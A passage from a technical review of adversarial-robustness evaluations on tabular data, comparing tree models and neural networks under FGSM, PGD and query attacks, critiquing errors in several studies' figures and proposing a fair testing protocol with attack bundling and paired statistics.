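On the charging data, the tree models lost about a quarter of their detections and the networks about a sixth, even though the attacks were made against a network. The MLP was the best of the six models both before and after the attack, which is fairly good evidence for using it on this task. The second network lost a similar share but caught fewer anomalies than the tree models at this budget.

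Meskini and colleagues point out that the networks declined less than the trees on the sensor data, but the networks started with much lower detection rates. Every tree model still caught more than 80% of the anomalies under attack, while neither network caught 60% even without an attack. The test was also small. All the sensor figures are multiples of 1/134, which suggests that there were only 134 anomalies, each worth about 0.7 percentage points.

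These detection rates are more reliable than the paper's table of attack success rates. The paper's formula defines success as the share of anomalies that the model misses. Without any attack, the random forest missed 9% of the charging anomalies, but the table lists 1.39%. The table therefore makes the attacks look far weaker than they were.

The study also tests whether attacks overfit to the model they were made on. Attacks on the image network ResNet-50 had transferred much better to VGG-16 when each step kept some of the direction of earlier steps. In this study, that change made almost no difference. On the charging data, the random forest caught 67.7% of the anomalies under the modified attack and 68.2% under ordinary PGD.

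#### A forest that collapsed

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reported a much larger gap between a forest and networks. The models sorted traffic from connected devices into 12 classes, one of them harmless. The study directly attacked an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, and a network that the paper calls convolutional, although it consists of six fully connected layers. It tested a random forest on the records altered to attack the second network. The figures are accuracies.

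| Attack | Source network, direct | LSTM, direct | Random forest, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

A budget of 0.01 lets each feature change by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. The forest and the networks faced different kinds of attack, but this doesn't weaken the evidence that the forest is vulnerable. A thorough direct attack on the forest would find at least as many errors, so its true accuracy under attack at this budget is at most about 27%. At ε = 0.1, PGD brought all three models to about the same accuracy.

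The forest's accuracy stayed close to 26.9%, the share of harmless traffic in the test set, as the budget changed. A forest that labelled almost every altered record as harmless would produce these figures and miss nearly all the intrusions. The paper's F1 scores also fit this explanation, although its text describes harmless traffic as the class on which the forest failed.

The choice of features may have made the forest unusually fragile. The 30 inputs included an identifier and a time for each connection. If the researchers who collected the data ran each type of intrusion at a different time, a forest could learn to recognise an intrusion by when it happened, and a tiny shift in the time could then move a record across many thresholds. A detector in real use could not rely on this shortcut, because it would have to work on days it had never seen. The networks had the same inputs and did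 far better at ε = 0.01, but the size of the gap may not carry over to a forest trained without the identifier and time.

### Did FGSM really transfer better than PGD?

Alevcan and colleagues concluded that FGSM is a better choice than PGD for attacking a random forest through a neural network. Their forest had 200 trees and used 30 features to classify programs from EMBER, a public malware dataset, as malicious or harmless. They made the attacks on a small network trained to reproduce the forest's answers. The network reached 74% accuracy on the test files, compared with 88.2% for the forest.

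Success rates peaked at 52.9% for FGSM and 45.2% for PGD, but they count every file that the forest got wrong, including the 11.8% it had misclassified before the attack. The table also gives the share of initially correct answers that the attack made wrong, assuming that no wrong answers became right. If some did, the true shares are higher.

| ε | FGSM, all files | FGSM, files first right | PGD, all files | PGD, files first right |
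|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 8% | 16.0% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 23% | 27.8% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 38% | 36.2% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 47% | 43.7% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 46% | 45.2% | 38% |

At the smallest budget, the adjustment reduces FGSM's success from 18.9% to about 8%, but FGSM still beats PGD at every budget. Alevcan and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but their test treats the eight budgets as separate results. All eight used the same source, the same forest and the same files, so the test doesn't show that FGSM would beat PGD with a different pair of models.

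#### Overfitting or smaller changes?

Alevcan and colleagues blame overfitting, but PGD's changes were also 16% to 23% smaller than FGSM's in L2, depending on the budget. FGSM moves every feature to the limit, while PGD can move a feature forwards and then back.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of FGSM and PGD attacks of equal size. At ε = 0.10, PGD's changes were 78% as large as FGSM's, which is about the size of FGSM's changes at ε = 0.078. Interpolating between the nearest budgets gives FGSM a success rate of about 39.7% at that size, compared with 36.2% for PGD. This narrows the gap from 9.2 percentage points to 3.5. The same adjustment at every budget above 0.01 removes about half of the average gap, but it makes no difference at ε = 0.20, where FGSM's success had already levelled off.

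Size therefore seems to explain a good part of FGSM's advantage. The rest could come from overfitting, or from trees responding to which thresholds a change crosses rather than to its total length. FGSM also beat PGD when Rajhans and Khawarey attacked a neural network directly. Overfitting to a source can't explain that result, because the source model was also the target. But their PGD took steps too small to reach the limit, a problem Alevcan and colleagues didn't have.

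#### The transferability score

Alevcan and colleagues also report a transferability score, the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. For FGSM at ε = 0.15, the score is 0.802 and the success rate on the forest is 52.9%, which implies a success rate of about 66% on the source (0.529/0.802).

The same calculation gives a success rate on the source of about 66% for both attacks at all eight budgets. That can't be right if success on the source rose with the budget, as the paper's text describes. The most likely explanation is that all the scores use the same fixed number for the source. If so, the score adds no information beyond the success rate on the forest, and FGSM's 19.4% lead in the average score is just its lead in that success rate.

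The overfitting argument predicts that PGD should fool the source model more often than FGSM does, and the target model less often. If the scores mean that both attacks fooled the source equally often, they can't support the first half of that prediction.

The paper's resilience index has a clearer error. The index combines accuracy, attack success and how easily a second detector identifies the attack, and higher values mean a more resilient model. The paper gives the forest 54.99 under FGSM and 49.76 under PGD, which would make it more resilient to the attack that fooled it more often. Applying the formula to the paper's own figures gives about 47 under FGSM and 55 under PGD.

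Alevcan and colleagues did not require the altered feature lists to correspond to working programs. Many of the 30 features are counts or yes-or-no flags, such as the number of imported functions or the presence of a digital signature, and a gradient step turns them into fractions. They accept that their success rates are upper estimates for this reason. An attacker who had to keep the malware working could make fewer changes, and the study doesn't show whether FGSM would still do better than PGD then.

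## How should a fair comparison be set up?

Several of the comparisons so far took place under unequal conditions. In Alevcan and colleagues' study, PGD made smaller changes than FGSM did, and Djilani and colleagues' attack on tree models lacked one of its two stages. A test that follows these steps avoids most such problems:

1. **Fix what the attacker wants, knows and may change.** Carlini and colleagues point out that without such a statement, nobody can prove a claim of robustness wrong. They advise assuming that the attacker knows how the model works, because its owner can't count on keeping that secret. For a tree model, this means an attacker who can read the thresholds.
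2. **Use the same rows and the same feature scaling for every model.** In the July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarey, one neural network's index under FGSM was 0.610 in one experiment and 0.677 in another, which they put down to different test rows.
3. **Choose several attacks that suit each family, and tune them.** An attack's default settings suit the models its designers tested, and may fail on others.
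4. **Count an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it.** An attacker needs only one method to work.
5. **Add transfer attacks from several source models.** These can expose weaknesses that a poor direct attack misses, as they did for the random forest on the credit data.
6. **Report accuracy at every budget, accuracy without an attack, and what the attacks cost.** Rankings can change with the budget, and one model may look weaker only because its attacks had more queries or computing time. Itzhakev and colleagues also check how many altered records look out of place among real records of the class the model now gives them.

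The attacks themselves don't have to be the same for every family, since FGSM can't test a tree.

### Taking the worst case for each input

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on five fraudulent payments, all of which the model catches when nobody alters them.

| Payment | Attack A | Attack B | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gets through | caught | gets through |
| 2 | gets through | caught | gets through |
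| 3 | gets through | gets through | gets through |
| 4 | caught | gets through | gets through |
| 5 | caught | caught | caught |
| Success rate | 60% | 40% | 80% |

A fraudster who can try both attacks gets four payments through, but using either attack alone gets at most three through. The combined success rate is higher than both separate rates whenever each attack succeeds on an input where the other fails.

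On a second model, attack A gets payments 1, 2 and 3 through and attack B gets only 1 and 2 through. The separate rates are again 60% and 40%, but the combined rate is 60%. The second model is more robust than the first, but a table of separate success rates would not show this.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this method attack bundling and shows how large the error can be without it. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 inputs, the highest success rate of any single attack is 1%, even though the model is vulnerable on every input.

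Bundling assumes that the attacker can find out which attempt worked, either by querying the target or by testing on a copy of it. An attacker who can do neither has to choose one version of each input in advance. Goodfellow suggests choosing the version that fools the most source models. The combined rate over many transfer attacks overstates the danger from such an attacker, though it still measures the model's weakness correctly.

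An extra attack can raise the combined rate but never lower it, so a family that faces ten attacks will tend to look weaker than one that faces two. The unaltered input should also count as an attempt, since an attacker can always leave it unchanged. Accuracy under attack then can't exceed accuracy without an attack.

### AutoAttack, and why it doesn't cover trees

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) applies this idea to image networks with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. Two are versions of PGD, one (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and the last is Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

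The PGD versions adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε and check progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss so far has stopped improving, they halve the step size and return to the best point found.

They differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a network is very confident. The other uses this loss:

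−(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network can't seem robust just because its scores are large. The choice of version can greatly change the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy kept 79.7% under the cross-entropy version but only 41.2% under the other.

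Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic defended models. In 48 cases they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For one network, the original paper reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, but robust accuracy was 40.0% and 32.3% under the two PGD versions, 20.4% under Square Attack, and 18.5% under all four attacks together.

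Square Attack was the strongest single attack on that network even though it uses no gradient. It also reduced accuracy the most, or tied for the most, on all nine MNIST networks. A fair test of a neural network should therefore include query attacks, which the July 2026 study ran only on trees.

AutoAttack doesn't work as a full suite for trees because three of its four attacks need gradients. Its difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss also doesn't work for the many tabular tasks with only two classes, because the loss uses the third-highest score, and the targeted version that AutoAttack runs needs at least four classes. For a two-class network, a tester can use the plain difference between the two scores instead.

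A similar suite for trees could combine Square Attack, HopSkipJump and the leaf search by Zhang and colleagues, with an exact solver for models that are small enough. But as in the digit benchmark, using exact results only for the trees would make the network look better, because attacks on the network may miss some of its weaknesses.

Even for image networks, Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum. Carlini and colleagues want testers to also ask why existing attacks might fail on a particular model, then design an attack that would succeed.

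### How a step size made PGD look weak

In both of Rajhans and Khawarey's studies, PGD did less damage than FGSM because its default steps were too short to use the whole budget. The table gives their full step-size results for the network on the UNSW-NB15 data. Each run used ten steps, and the maximum budget was 0.30.

| Attack | Furthest a feature can move | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
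| PGD, steps of 0.01 (the default) | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |

PGD beat FGSM only when its steps were large enough to reach the perturbation limit. With the default steps, raising that limit from 0.10 to 0.30 did not make PGD more effective, and that range makes up two thirds of the index.

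Rajhans and Khawarey correctly blame the step size, but they get the arithmetic wrong. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, not 0.30 as they write, so PGD falls short at large budgets and not, as they believe, at small ones. They also describe the problem as specific to tabular data measured in standard deviations, but steps that are too small cause it on any data.

They recommend a step of ε divided by the number of steps, which is 0.03 at the largest budget. With this step, a feature reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction all ten times. Croce and Hein tried three fixed step sizes on image networks and most often got the best results with ε/4, which would be 0.075 here. A tester can catch this kind of mistake by recording the largest change each attack made.

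### When models seem to improve under attack

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three models on nearly 400,000 peer-to-peer loans, which individuals fund through an online platform, to predict which borrowers would repay. They then retrained each model on a mixture of 80% ordinary records and 20% records altered by their version of FGSM. The attack could change four features, including income and the debt-to-income ratio, each by up to 10% of its range. The table shows the share of defaults that each model detected.

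| Model | Training | No attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| Logistic regression | With FGSM records | 71.0% | 86.8% |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Neural network | With FGSM records | 68.4% | 84.7% |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 75.9% | 65.6% |
| Transformer | With FGSM records | 68.4% | 94.4% |

After retraining, all three models caught far more defaults under attack than without one. This can't be true robustness, because it would mean that lenders benefit when applicants cheat.

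The paper doesn't state whether the attack was recomputed for each retrained model, but the logistic regression figures show that it can't have been. Logistic regression's score is linear, so an FGSM step towards "repaid" lowers the predicted default risk of every altered record under the model used to compute the step. If the attack had been recomputed, the share of defaults caught could only have fallen or stayed the same, but it rose by almost 16 points. The altered records were probably computed on the model with ordinary training, which would make this a transfer attack from an earlier version of the target.

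#### How an attack can give away the answer

The direction in which FGSM moves each feature depends on the true label, so the change can reveal the label. In this study, the attack apparently altered only the loans that defaulted. The logistic regression models correctly classified the same share of repaid loans with and without the attack, 83.9% before retraining and 86.0% after.

Suppose all real incomes lie between 0.02 and 0.08 after scaling, and the attack adds 0.1 to the scaled income of everyone who later defaults. Their incomes now lie between 0.12 and 0.18, where there are no other applicants. A retrained model can catch all of them with the rule "above 0.1 means default", without learning anything about who repays. An applicant who knew the rule would add less to avoid being caught.

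The actual shift in income may have been just as conspicuous. Before cleaning, the highest income in the data was about $8.7 million and the average about $74,000, so a tenth of the range would be about $870,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling but don't give the limits they used, so the shift may have been smaller.

They acknowledge that the retrained models learn to recognise the shift, but still present the gains as robustness. A better test would recompute the attack for every retrained model. It would also choose which records to alter without looking at the outcome, since applicants don't know whether they will default, and those who will repay also want their loans approved.

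The problem would also have been visible if the unaltered record had been counted as an attempt. The retrained transformer would then have caught at most 68.4% of defaults instead of 94.4%, little more than the 65.6% it caught under attack before retraining. Label leakage may also explain why the intrusion detector in Rajhans and Khawarey's first study had an index after training on FGSM examples that was higher than its accuracy without an attack.

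### Choosing transfer attacks

A model can look safe under transfer attacks because the tester made the attacks on a single, poorly chosen source model. In the 2026 image benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an attack made on ResNet-50 fooled Swin, a network with a very different design, on 28.1% of images. The same kind of attack fooled Swin on 65.3% of images when it was made on ResNet-50 and three other networks at once.

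The benchmark also shows how weak comparisons can make new attacks look better than they are. The attack VMI-FGSM averaged a 52.7% success rate across 13 models and defences. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, so a tester who picks the newest attack may get a weaker one.

A fair comparison of attacks needs more than one target, because the ranking can change with the target. An attack that resizes and pads the image (DIM) beat one that shifts it (TIM) by 57.1% to 38.9% on Inception-v3, an ordinary network. Against DiffPure, a defence meant to clean images before classification, TIM did better, by 32.3% to 19.9%.

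Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks of the same kind, because attacks of different kinds can often be combined. They also want papers to report how much computation each attack uses, since many recent attacks do better by calculating gradients on many copies of each image. They advise saving altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, because a real attacker would have to send a file. For tabular data, the equivalent is to convert each altered record back to its original format, with whole numbers and one category per field, before giving it to the target model.

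### How much could chance explain?

A success rate measured on a few hundred inputs is only an estimate. If the rate is p and the test has n inputs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At success rates near 50%, the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points for the 120 records in Rajhans and Khawarey's HopSkipJump tests and ±6 for the 300 in their other query attacks. This margin reflects only chance in which inputs were tested and doesn't account for damaging changes that an attack failed to find.

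Testing two models on the same inputs makes smaller differences detectable. Suppose an attack breaks 150 of 300 inputs on model A and 129 on model B, a difference of 7 points. If the models had faced separate sets of 300, the margin on that difference would be about ±8 points, so chance could explain it. Now suppose they faced the same 300:

| | B fails | B survives |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 114 | 36 |
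| A survives | 15 | 135 |

The 249 inputs on which the models agree are no evidence of which is more robust. Of the 51 on which they disagree, A fails on 36 and B on 15. If the models were equally vulnerable, either would be equally likely to fail on each of these, and a split this uneven would happen only about once in 200 tests. This calculation is McNemar's test. Comparing the models input by input also shrinks the margin of error on the difference to about ±5 points, but it requires the result for each input, which papers seldom publish.

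However, a paired test compares two particular trained models, and retraining the same kind of model may give a different result. To compare families, a researcher should train each one several times, using the same series of data splits for both, and look at how the difference between them varies. Five-fold cross-validation, which Niewzwaag and colleagues used, partly does this, but any two of its training sets share three quarters of their rows, so the results vary less than they would with new data.

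Rajhans and Khawarey checked the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost with five seeds, varying the data split, the model and the test records. They didn't do the same for the gap between XGBoost and the random forest under Square Attack, which was 0.022 on the NF-ToN-IoT data. They also report two index values for an ordinary random forest under Square Attack on the phishing data, 0.793 and 0.769, which differ by 0.024.
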